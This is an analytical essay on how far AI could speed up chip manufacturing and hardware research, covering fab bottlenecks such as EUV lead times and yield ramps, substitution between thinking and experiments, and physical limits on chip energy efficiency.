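In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates how much AI could speed up the expansion of chip production. The estimate assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives tomorrow and can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. SEMI projects that world capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below will grow by 14% a year. The engineer guesses that AI would raise this to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

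After three years, there would be 8% to 11% more advanced capacity than without AI.

The engineer expects AI to help a great deal with some of the work. It could find the causes of defects, search for better machine settings, plan factories and train technicians, and it might do engineering work 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people do now. Four kinds of physical work would still set the pace:

- **EUV machines.** They have lead times of 12 to 18 months. Assembly takes four to five months, and installation in the fab brings the total to between seven and nine. Suppliers have to grind optics and expand their own factories, which AI planning doesn't do for them.
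- **Yield.** Fabs at the leading edge have historically needed one to two years of wafer runs to raise it, partly because some faults appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day. Sensors may also miss the signal that an AI system would need.
- **Waiting times.** Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults appear.
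- **Construction.** A fab takes 18 to 38 months to build, depending on the country. Better planning might save three to six months.

The engineer thinks humanoid robots would change little. Machines already move and process the wafers in an advanced fab, and people mostly do maintenance and repairs. A robot that put the wrong seal into a $300 million machine would cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before relying on them. The industry is short of technicians, but a starter course takes only eight to ten weeks, so training more people would be easier than building millions of robots.

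The engineer also lists five things that would count against the estimate. One is simulation good enough to predict yield without running wafers. Another is ASML going from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The others are faster construction methods, such as concrete that hardens in hours, a new way to print chips without EUV machines, and examples of other industries where automation removed the need for repeated physical trials.

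### How much weight the estimate can bear

The engineer has over three years' experience with AI in fabs and claims 70–80% confidence in the list of bottlenecks. The list is credible and agrees with most of the evidence on wafer runs. The growth rates are much less well supported. The engineer calls them "ultimately a guess", and the post contains no calculation deriving them from the bottlenecks. They are the present growth rates multiplied by 1.2 and 1.3.

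The post also gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. ASML's own figures show the yearly number is right. The engineer used an AI model heavily for research and writing, and the post carries a LessWrong notice against work that relies on language models. The engineer says every source was checked, but this error remained.

ASML's recent expansion is the strongest evidence against such a low estimate. The company plans to supply about 110 machines in 2028, up from 44 in 2025. That is an average increase of 36% a year, in response to demand and without AI that can do all office work. It is still well short of the 200 machines that would change the engineer's mind. Chip capacity also won't necessarily grow by 36% a year, since it depends on all the machines already in fabs, and newer chips need more EUV layers. But the plan suggests that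 the supply of machines can grow faster than the post assumes when customers pay for it.

Forethought's researchers expect that AI might shorten the delays themselves, for example by inventing faster ways to build chip factories, but they don't estimate by how much. The engineer treats most of these delays as fixed for the next two to three years. That seems reasonable over so short a period, because anyone who invents a faster method still has to build something with it, but it is a much less safe assumption over ten years.

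More importantly for hardware research, the engineer's estimate is about how many chips the world can make, not how good they are. If a new design doubles each chip's performance at the same cost, price-performance doubles even if no fab expands. So research could move fast while capacity grows slowly. But when an improvement needs machines or buildings that don't exist yet, a shortage of machines also limits how soon it reaches customers.

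### Which advances need new machines?

Hardware advances differ widely in how much new equipment they require.

| Type of advance | What has to happen first | Time in recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| New chip architecture | A tape-out on an existing process | About a year from tape-out to sale for Nvidia's Rubin |
| New recipe for installed machines | Wafer runs to test it | Two to four months per full run |
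| New transistor, mostly on existing types of machine | New process steps, then a new node | Five years for gate-all-around, from industrial demonstration to production |
| Better version of a known machine | Development, assembly and installation | Two and a half years for High-NA, from first shipment to first product |
| New kind of machine | All of the above, plus new suppliers | 13 years for EUV, from first prototypes to first product |

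A tenfold speed-up would have to multiply price-performance by 23 in its first year. A machine whose design began at the start of that year could contribute nothing, because building and installing it would take most of the year even if the design were finished at once. The gain would have to come from new architectures, new recipes and machines already close to completion. Forethought expects developers to work in roughly this order, starting with chip designs that don't require changes to factories.

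Chipmakers can do more with existing machines than the history of EUV might suggest. Intel introduced FinFETs without EUV, and chipmakers could make 7-nanometre chips on the older deep-ultraviolet machines. But ASML estimates that the older machines need 34 lithography steps to make a 7-nanometre chip, compared with nine on EUV machines. The extra steps add about a month to each wafer run, so a company that uses older machines to avoid waiting for new ones slows every later experiment on the process.

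## If AI did all the thinking, how fast could hardware research go?

Besides running experiments, hardware engineers decide what to test, interpret the results and design the next version. Suppose AI could do all of this thinking instantly, or in any quantity, while fabs and laboratories stayed as they are. The speedup would depend on how much of the research is thinking, and on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

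### Who does the research and what the money buys

TSMC spent NT$246 billion, or 6.5% of its revenue, on research and development in 2025. Its *2025 Sustainability Report* gives the sum as $7.92 billion, 3.6 times as much as in 2016. The company had 90,557 employees at the end of the year, including 44,690 it classes as professionals and 24,917 technicians. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, put the number of researchers in Taiwan at 10,000 and said an American centre would have another 1,000, according to Taiwan News' *TSMC CEO stresses most R&D will stay in Taiwan* (2025).

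Wei's figure may leave out people who do research in TSMC's fabs. TSMC has a central research organisation that develops new processes and packaging, but its fabs also do research to improve the yield, stability and efficiency of existing processes. A fab engineer who spends half the week tracking down defects is doing hardware research, even without a research job title.

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. That was 14% of its sales, more than twice the share TSMC spent. ASML has over 44,000 employees. Some of its research staff mainly coordinate the others, and it plans to cut about 1,700 jobs from the management structure around its research departments, according to IO+'s *ASML posts record profits but also wave of layoffs*.

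We can roughly estimate how much of TSMC's research budget goes to people. Pay and benefits averaged about $136,000 per employee in 2025, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. At that rate, 10,000 researchers cost $1.4 billion, or 17% of the budget. Researchers probably earn more than the average employee, and if they earn twice as much, their share is 34%. The rest would go to costs such as test wafers, masks, chemicals and machine time. TSMC needed plenty of wafers in 2025 because it was raising the yield of its 2-nanometre process while setting up the basic steps of a later one, A14.

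The estimate depends heavily on Wei's round number. If the budget also pays for another 10,000 fab engineers at the higher rate, the share for people rises to 69%. Pay is also an imperfect measure of thinking. The share overstates thinking because researchers spend some of their time on hands-on work, but it also leaves out the salaries of the engineers who designed TSMC's machines, which are part of the machines' price.

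### What is hard to hand over

Some of what chip engineers know isn't in any document. Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany to learn a process that IBM had already developed, which suggests that written instructions weren't enough. Chipmakers also needed one or two process nodes to learn how to use EUV machines that ASML had already built and tested. An AI system could in principle learn this knowledge the way people do, by following many wafers through the machines. But it would depend on sensors, and an engineer standing next to a machine may notice something that no sensor records.

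Much of the knowledge that companies do write down stays secret. In 2025, TSMC registered 154,596 trade secrets and filed 9,722 patent applications, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The trade secret count partly reflects a campaign to get employees to record what they know. The target for the year was 60,000, and the company wants more than a million registrations by 2030. Such records would help an AI system inside TSMC take over research, but not one trained only on public text.

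Data are just as unevenly spread. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, so its engineers have thousands of designs to learn from. Neither a newcomer such as Rapidus nor an AI developer has comparable data. Rival companies probably repeat many of each other's failed experiments. A system with access to all their results could avoid the repetition, but the companies have strong commercial reasons not to share them.

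More likely, each company would bring AI in itself. In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI for a stake of about 11%. The two companies plan to explore using AI models in ASML's products, research and operations. ASML hopes to bring products to market sooner, but its chief executive did not say how much sooner when he described the deal.

The hardest work to hand over to AI is hands-on work, such as repairing pumps, replacing worn parts and cutting samples open for the microscope. The consultancy McKinsey has estimated that the American industry could be short of 90,000 skilled technicians. AI that did all of engineers' office work would leave those jobs unfilled, and might worsen the shortage by proposing more experiments than the technicians could support.

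### If thinking and experiments take turns

To see what these limits imply, suppose that thinking is 60% of the input to hardware research, the share that Forethought assumes, and physical experiments are the other 40%. The simplest case is a project in which the two alternate. Engineers plan a test, wait for the result, think about it and plan the next. If thinking becomes k times as fast and experiments m times as fast, then:

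speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.6/k + 0.4/m)

With instant thinking, 0.6/k is zero. If experiments take as long as before (m = 1), the project still needs 40% of its original time, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. A tenfold speed-up would also require experiments to run four times as fast, so that they take 10% of the original project time instead of 40%.

Very fast thinking is almost as good as instant thinking. If AI thinks 100 times as fast as people, experiments have to be 4.3 times as fast for the whole project to go ten times as fast. If AI thinks only ten times as fast, experiments have to be ten times as fast too.

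### If thinking can replace experiments

Taking turns is a pessimistic assumption, because a team with more time to think can choose better experiments and may need fewer of them. Economists often describe this kind of replacement with a Cobb-Douglas function:

E = T^0.6 × X^0.4

E is effective research effort, T is the amount of thinking and X is the amount of experimentation, each measured as a multiple of today's level. If X stays at 1, E reaches 10 when T reaches 10^(1/0.6), or about 46. So about 46 times as much thinking would raise effort tenfold without any extra experiments. In this function, enough thinking can raise effort to any level.

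A more general function covers the Cobb-Douglas case and many others:

E = [0.6 × T^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.4 × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The new symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. It measures how strongly a laboratory changes its mix of thinking and experiments when their relative price changes. If thinking becomes half as expensive compared with experiments, the laboratory will use 2^σ times as much thinking per experiment. At σ = 0 the mix doesn't change, because each experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

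When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the thinking term shrinks towards zero as T grows. With unlimited thinking and today's experiments, only the second term is left:

ceiling on E = 0.4^(σ/(σ−1))

| σ | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply effort | Thinking needed for ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | Out of reach |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | Out of reach |
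| 0.7 | 8.5 times | Out of reach |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 820 times today's |
| 0.8 | 39 times | 190 times |
| 0.9 | 3,800 times | 70 times |
| 1 | No ceiling | 46 times |
| 2 | No ceiling | 21 times |

Ten times the effort is possible only if σ is above about 0.72. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is the same 2.5 as before, because the general function then reduces to the formula for taking turns. The ceiling rises steeply between 0.7 and 0.9, so an estimate of σ in that range would have to be precise to be useful.

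If unlimited thinking can multiply research effort by ten with today's experiments, it could also match today's effort with a tenth of the experiments. So anyone who believes that thinking alone can bring a tenfold speed-up must also believe that a perfect thinker could maintain the present pace of progress with a tenth of the test wafers.

These figures are for effective effort, E. The pace of progress increases by less, because the parallelization penalty means it rises only with E^λ. At λ = 0.5, ten times the pace takes 100 times the effective effort. The Cobb-Douglas case then requires about 2,150 times as much thinking instead of 46, and the lowest σ that allows a tenfold speedup rises from 0.72 to 0.83. With σ at 0.8, even unlimited thinking would speed up progress only about sixfold.

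A ceiling also becomes more of a problem over time. With returns to research of 5, effort has to grow by a factor of 1.9 each year to keep up the tenfold pace. Even if λ is 1, research with σ at 0.8 would start at ten times today's effort and reach its ceiling of 39 times in a little over two years. After that, the pace would drop unless companies ran more experiments.

### What if thinking is less than 60%?

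Judging by the lower estimates for TSMC, thinking could be a much smaller share of process research. It could be a larger share of chip design, since nearly all the work before tape-out is done on computers. The table repeats the calculation for the two TSMC estimates, the assumed 60% and a hypothetical 80%, again without the parallelization penalty.

| Share of thinking | Limit if the two take turns | Thinking needed for ten times the effort at σ = 1 | Lowest σ that allows ten times the effort |
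|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2 times | 760,000 times today's | 0.93 |
| 34% | 1.5 times | 870 times | 0.85 |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 46 times | 0.72 |
| 80% | 5 times | 18 times | 0.59 |

If thinking's share is 17%, thinking alone will almost certainly not speed up research tenfold unless it can replace experiments very easily. A firm figure for that share would therefore be about as useful as one for σ.

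When thinking and experiments take turns, the speedup depends on each one's share of the time, which can differ from its share of the money. For a single chip, 60% is a reasonable estimate of thinking's share of the time. A chip that takes 18 months to design and another 12 to manufacture and test fits that estimate, although some of the 18 months is spent waiting for simulations and layout tools.

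For a process team, a 60% share for thinking looks too high. If a priority wafer run takes 60 days, engineers would have to spend 90 days on analysis and planning after every run for thinking to make up that much of the learning cycle. If they spend two weeks, thinking is 19% of the cycle, and doing it instantly makes the cycle only 1.2 times as fast. Even with instant thinking, the fab would have to finish a run in about a week to shorten the 74-day cycle tenfold. With instant thinking and Rapidus's promised 15-day urgent runs, the cycle would be almost five times as fast.

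### Evidence from AI laboratories

The closest measurements of σ come from AI research, where the experiments are training runs and the scarce physical input is computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and they measured how much more computing per employee the companies used in response.

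The answer depends on what counts as an experiment. In the basic model, the input is the amount of computing, and σ is estimated at 2.58. This means companies used about six times as much computing per employee each time its price halved relative to wages. On that estimate, computing and researchers can easily replace each other, and in the hypothetical hardware case, about 19 times as much thinking would bring ten times the effort.

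The second model accounts for the growth of AI models, which means that a test close to the size of the latest one needs more computing every year. Its input is the number of these near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Computing got cheaper, but experiments grew so much that the price of each one rose faster than wages. With this input, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

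Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The basic model has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely.

Both models use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This is especially damaging for the second model, because a fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

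The idea behind the second model fits chip fabrication better than the basic model does. Wafer runs have tended to get longer and more expensive with each process node, much as training runs got larger, and a team can't answer a question about a 2-nanometre process by using cheap wafers from a 28-nanometre line. This is a reason to expect a low σ in fabrication, though not to trust the value of zero.

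The comparison is too pessimistic about hardware in one way. At an AI company, artificial researchers run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so using more chips for thinking may leave fewer for testing. In a fab, thinking and testing hardly compete, because an AI system that analyses wafers doesn't use them up.

### Evidence from published research

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collected data on 151 deep learning models for two computer vision tasks, from papers published between 2012 and 2021. They compared papers from around the same time to see how a model's performance depended on the computing power used and the skill of the researchers who built it.

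They found that an efficient research team would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing, leaving 56% to 71% for people, a range that includes the 60% assumed for hardware. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. If chip research worked like computer vision, more thinking could increase research effort without limit, and a tenfold increase would take 26 to 61 times as much thinking.

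The estimate of σ = 1 is less certain than the tight clustering suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues used an approximation that is most accurate when σ is near 1, so it is better at confirming a value of 1 than at detecting one far from it. Published papers also mostly describe experiments that worked, so the resources used in earlier failed experiments are easy to miss.

The same estimates show how much the parallelization penalty matters. When computing and skill both doubled, progress rose by only 34% to 39%. Based on the combined figures for both tasks, skill alone would have to rise 2,300-fold to 4,000-fold to make progress ten times as fast. We shouldn't take those numbers too literally, since skill has no natural unit. Besiroglu and colleagues measured it with a neural network that predicts a paper's citations and its journal's standing.

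They expect their main findings to carry over to other fields, because deep learning uses similar methods nearly everywhere. But they caution that extra computing may achieve less where data are harder to get. Computer vision has plenty of labelled images, whereas protein folding depends on slow, expensive laboratory work for its data. A new fabrication process has the same problem, because its data come from wafers that somebody first has to run.

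Besiroglu and colleagues also collected figures on the physical share of research elsewhere. At American universities, equipment and software made up about 6% of research spending in science and engineering in 2020. The share was 15% in physics and materials science, and between 7% and 11% in engineering. Among Belgian companies it was below 15%. These figures probably understate the physical share of chip research. The university figures leave out supplies such as wafers and chemicals, and a university laboratory doesn't have to raise the yield of a process with a thousand steps. The accounts of a company like TSMC are a better guide, even though dividing them involves a lot of guesswork.

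### Evidence from chip fabrication

Lam Research's etching game shows directly how far better thinking reduced the need for experiments, though it wasn't designed to estimate σ. When an algorithm took over partway from the best engineer, the cost fell by half. If thinking could never do more than halve the cost of experiments, the ceiling would be 2 and σ would be about 0.43.

Thinking could certainly do more than that. A player who knew enough to name the right recipe on the first try would have spent $2,000 instead of the engineer's $105,000. Current AI systems know far more chemistry than the algorithms of 2023, so they should spend something between those two amounts. But nobody can work out the right recipe by thinking alone if it depends on an interaction that no one has yet measured.

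In a complete process, unlike the one-step game, only full wafer runs show how the steps affect each other, so experiments are harder to replace. But each finished wafer also holds evidence about every step it went through, more than people have time to analyse. A system with unlimited time to think could learn more from the same wafer.

### Does physical work cap the gain?

Whitfill and Wu describe a dispute about AI research that applies to chips with little change. Sceptics argue that researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and that more thinking doesn't give them more machines to test on, so better ideas have to wait to be tested. Others reply that more thinking lets researchers design experiments more carefully, discard the weak ones, and learn from small tests what used to require large ones.

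Both arguments are sound within limits, and they disagree about how much small tests can help. Whitfill and Wu's second model accounts for small tests with a number for how much smaller an experiment can be and still predict the full-scale result. If that number is 1,000, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the computing needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu treat the number as fixed, but it would rise if AI kept getting better at predicting from small tests. The supply of useful experiments would then grow without new equipment.

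In a fab, short loops and simulation serve as small tests. AI should be able to learn more from them, particularly where engineers understand the physics well. But a short loop leaves out later steps, and more thinking can't replace the missing measurements. The number will therefore probably rise a good deal for questions about single steps and much less for the yield of a whole process.

A second reply is that AI will also take over the physical work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar shift in AI research. It assumes that research tasks can't easily replace each other (σ between 0 and 1). In its model, though, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI becomes more capable, so the bottleneck shrinks too. In the hypothetical hardware project, the limit on the speedup would rise from 2.5 times to ten if the physical part fell from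 40% of the time to 10%.

However, automation would have to save time, not just labour. A robot that loads a furnace replaces a technician, but the wafer still spends as long in the furnace as before. The paper leaves the role of experiments to future research, so it gives no guidance on how quickly the physical part could shrink.

Companies could also pay for more experiments. The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of experiments, so at σ = 0.5, four times as many with unlimited thinking would bring ten times the effort. At σ = 0.7, 18% more experiments would be enough. If people account for 17% to 34% of TSMC's research budget, quadrupling the rest would cost another $16 billion to $20 billion a year, or 13% to 16% of its 2025 revenue. TSMC could start without new machines by giving research some of the capacity it now uses for customers' chips. That would be expensive when demand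 is high, but the company could afford it.

However, money does much less to shorten each wafer run. The optimists' case is therefore strongest for problems a team can divide into many independent tests, and weakest for the final stages of a new process, where each run depends on the previous run's result.

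## How much room for improvement do the laws of physics leave?

However much thinking and testing go into hardware research, chips can improve only until they reach a physical limit, and faster progress reaches it sooner. Enough room for 15 years of progress at the recent pace would last a year and a half at ten times that pace. The limit with the clearest estimates is on energy efficiency, the number of operations a chip can do with one joule of energy. (A 700-watt chip uses 700 joules a second.)

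### What holds back present chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, which consist of complementary pairs of transistors. Shortening a transistor's gate weakens its control over the current, so more leaks through when the transistor is off. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors would leak 520 watts. Nvidia's H100 has that many transistors and draws 700 watts in total. The same number of FinFETs, which are newer, three-dimensional transistors, would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

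Moving data is now a bigger problem than leakage. A chip has to charge a wire to send a signal through it. At a given voltage, a centimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it did when transistors were larger, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs, in femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules):

| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| One operation on 16-bit numbers | About 150 |
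| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | About 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as calculating with it, so efficient chips reuse each number many times before fetching another. Memory also delivers data at a limited rate, called its bandwidth. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls bandwidth the real bottleneck in AI chips, because processor cores sit idle until data arrives. Price-performance figures based on theoretical peak speed don't account for this idle time.

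Almost all the energy a chip uses turns into heat. The H100 gives off 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon. Stacking a second, equally active layer on top would double the heat without adding any surface area for cooling.

### The industry's plans up to 2041

The research centre imec updated its roadmap for the whole industry in May 2026. The table uses the dimensions in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and cell height is the other dimension of the standard cells that make up a chip's logic. Node names are labels that no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

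| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Density would rise only 3.2-fold in twelve years, or about 10% a year. If it doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would rise 64-fold. Even if a tenfold speed-up in research delivered all the planned shrinking in its first year, other improvements would still have to supply a factor of about seven to reach the 23-fold gain.

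The gate pitch stays at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5, so most of the later gains come from building upwards. Imec expects chipmakers to start using stacked transistors (CFETs) from A7. According to Always Be Curious, Intel's experiments with them shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%. Imec explains that even stacked transistors will eventually leak current as their gates get shorter, so for A2, around 2041, it plans to replace the silicon channel with a layer of material only atoms thick.

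Packaging could bring larger gains. Chipmakers plan to build a processor from several stacked layers and use the newest, most expensive process only for the layer that needs it. The interposer, the slab of silicon that connects a processor to its memory, would get transistors and fast memory of its own. Imec expects the interposer to hold 7.5 times as much memory per square millimetre by A2 as it does today. Imec also targets a 200-fold increase in data transfer per square millimetre between A14 and A2. If chipmakers meet these targets, real programs will speed up by more than you would expect from the density figures, because processors will spend less time waiting for data. But stacking traps heat, and Tom's Hardware notes that hotspots will get worse.

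### The energy limit of ordinary chips

To estimate how efficient CMOS chips could ever become, Ho and colleagues added up the least energy that one operation might need. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers, which need very little energy, and left out leakage because it was negligible in most of their cases. That leaves switching the transistors and charging the wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

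| Symbol | Meaning | Range for the best possible chip |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N | Transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C | Electrical capacity of a wire, per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L | Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The low end of the range for N is based on a bare circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers, which needs around 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch in any one operation. The upper end allows for the control circuits and other overhead in a real GPU. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the multiplication itself requires.

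Voltage matters a lot because the formula squares it. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but the difference between "on" and "off" becomes so small that correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Some researchers put the practical minimum as high as 0.5 volts.

A computer simulation drew random values from these ranges many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which Ho and colleagues convert to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

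The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. The room for improvement is 41-fold at one standard deviation below the central estimate and about 1,000-fold at one above. The ranges are partly judgement. N alone varies 100-fold, depending on how much overhead designers can remove while keeping the chip useful for different programs.

The industry has already used some of that room. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) listed a Meta chip that was 1.5 times as efficient as the H100, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still reported a yearly improvement of roughly 40% in 2026. If efficiency has grown at that rate since the H100 came out in 2022, the best chips are now almost four times as efficient as the H100, and about a 54-fold improvement remains of the original 207-fold.

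The limit applies only to chips that work broadly as they do now. Ho and colleagues exclude optical connections, carbon nanotubes, analog computing and circuits that calculate inside the memory. But imec plans to put optical connections on the interposer starting with the A10 node, so the industry may pass this limit by gradually moving to chips it doesn't cover.

### Landauer's limit and how to avoid it

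A more fundamental limit follows from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins (27°C), the formula gives 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could power about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. One 16-bit operation on an H100 uses enough energy for roughly 250 million erasures.

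Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate the room for improvement beyond CMOS. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it must erase at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. With about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips do about 10¹³, which leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude, rounded to 6 in its summary. The first 2 come from Ho and colleagues' estimate for ordinary chips.

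Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the larger number is optimistic because it assumes that every erasure takes the theoretical minimum energy and that moving data takes none. Ho and colleagues expect storing a bit reliably to take ten to a hundred times that minimum. If chips still lost that energy as heat, the total room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 4.5 and 5.5, even if moving data took no energy.

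Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only when a computer loses information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, so a gate that outputs 0 loses the information about which pair it received. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. A reversible computer would work out an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing information.

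To save energy, the circuits would also have to recover the charge they use. Today's chips charge and discharge their wires abruptly, which turns nearly all the stored energy into heat. Adiabatic circuits do this gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply. Ho and colleagues consider this very hard in digital CMOS, partly because designers would have to rework the circuits to avoid differences in signal timing.

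Speed is another difficulty, because halving the energy loss in the simplest adiabatic circuit makes it take twice as long. A chip that runs ten times slower to save energy does a tenth of the work for every dollar spent on it, so early reversible chips could improve energy efficiency but worsen price-performance.

### Cheaper chips and the cost of power

Price-performance measures computing per dollar of hardware, so a limit on energy efficiency doesn't cap it directly. Even without more efficient transistors, chips can become cheaper if yields rise, machines process more wafers or sellers accept lower profits. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners for the chip, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

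Electricity limits how far cheaper chips can reduce the total cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of running it for five years at about $3,000. If price-performance rises 23-fold in a year while energy efficiency stays the same, the same computing power costs $1,300 to buy but still $3,000 to run. Electricity then rises from 9% of the total cost to 70%. The total falls less than eightfold, and would fall only elevenfold even if the chips were free.

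If energy efficiency also improved by the full 207-fold, the electricity would cost under $15, and the total cost could fall by a factor of more than 2,000. Very cheap chips would also improve efficiency, because a company could buy more of them and run each at a lower voltage and speed. The energy limit is therefore a soft limit on price-performance, but a firm limit on how far the total cost of computing can fall if electricity prices don't. It also limits how much computing a data centre can do with a fixed power supply.

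### How long the room would last

The table shows how long each amount of room for improvement would last if energy efficiency had to improve as fast as price-performance. Price-performance would grow by 37% a year at the recent pace and 23-fold a year at ten times that pace.

| Room for improvement | At the recent pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 54-fold, the central estimate for CMOS less the likely gains since 2022 | 13 years | 1.3 years |
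| 2 orders of magnitude, Forethought's figure for the present paradigm | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000-fold, the high estimate for CMOS | 22 years | 2.2 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude, Forethought's total | 44 years | 4.4 years |

Forethought's two estimates of the room for improvement differ by a factor of 10,000, but at the tenfold pace the larger would last only about 2.3 years longer. Epoch estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023. Ten times that pace would use up 2 orders of magnitude in 1.2 years and 6 in 3.5 years.

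These times are also optimistic, because they assume that research is as productive near the limit as far from it. Forethought itself expects the returns to hardware research to fall as chips approach physical limits. GATE, a growth model covered later, caps hardware efficiency.

One year at ten times the pace would fit within the central estimate for CMOS, so physics doesn't rule out a short burst. A second year probably wouldn't fit unless price-performance improved much faster than energy efficiency. To sustain that pace, the industry would need a new kind of computing ready for mass production within about 18 months of the start.

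That would require research in materials and new devices, where progress has been slowest. Intel demonstrated stacked transistors in 2020, but imec's roadmap doesn't expect them until 2033, even though they still use silicon and ordinary CMOS logic. A tenfold speedup would cut those 13 years to about 16 months. Reversible computing would also need new circuits, new design software and probably new ways to write programs.

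Forethought argues that slow areas of research need not hold back the faster ones, because early progress in the fastest areas would help shorten delays in the slower ones. It also regards basic materials science as a smaller source of gains than chip design or ASML's work on lithography. That is plausible while the present paradigm still has room for improvement. Once that room runs out, materials science and new devices would become the main source of further gains in energy efficiency, and their delays would matter much more. AI would have to start speeding up this slow research well before the industry needed the results.

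### Past predictions that Moore's law would end

Many earlier estimates of a limit were wrong, which is a good reason to distrust any new one. According to the industry's own roadmap, quoted in *Looking to the Future*, publications have announced the end of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s, but each time one way of improving chips ran out, another replaced it.

In the early 2000s, for example, industry forecasts had leakage making up most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade, but Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that it accounted for less than 2%. The industry's 2015 roadmap predicted that by 2021 it would no longer pay to make transistors smaller, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). But TSMC ramped up 3-nanometre production in 2023, and imec still plans some shrinking up to 2038. The roadmap was closer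 on what would come next, since it expected manufacturers to turn to vertical stacking, which imec now plans.

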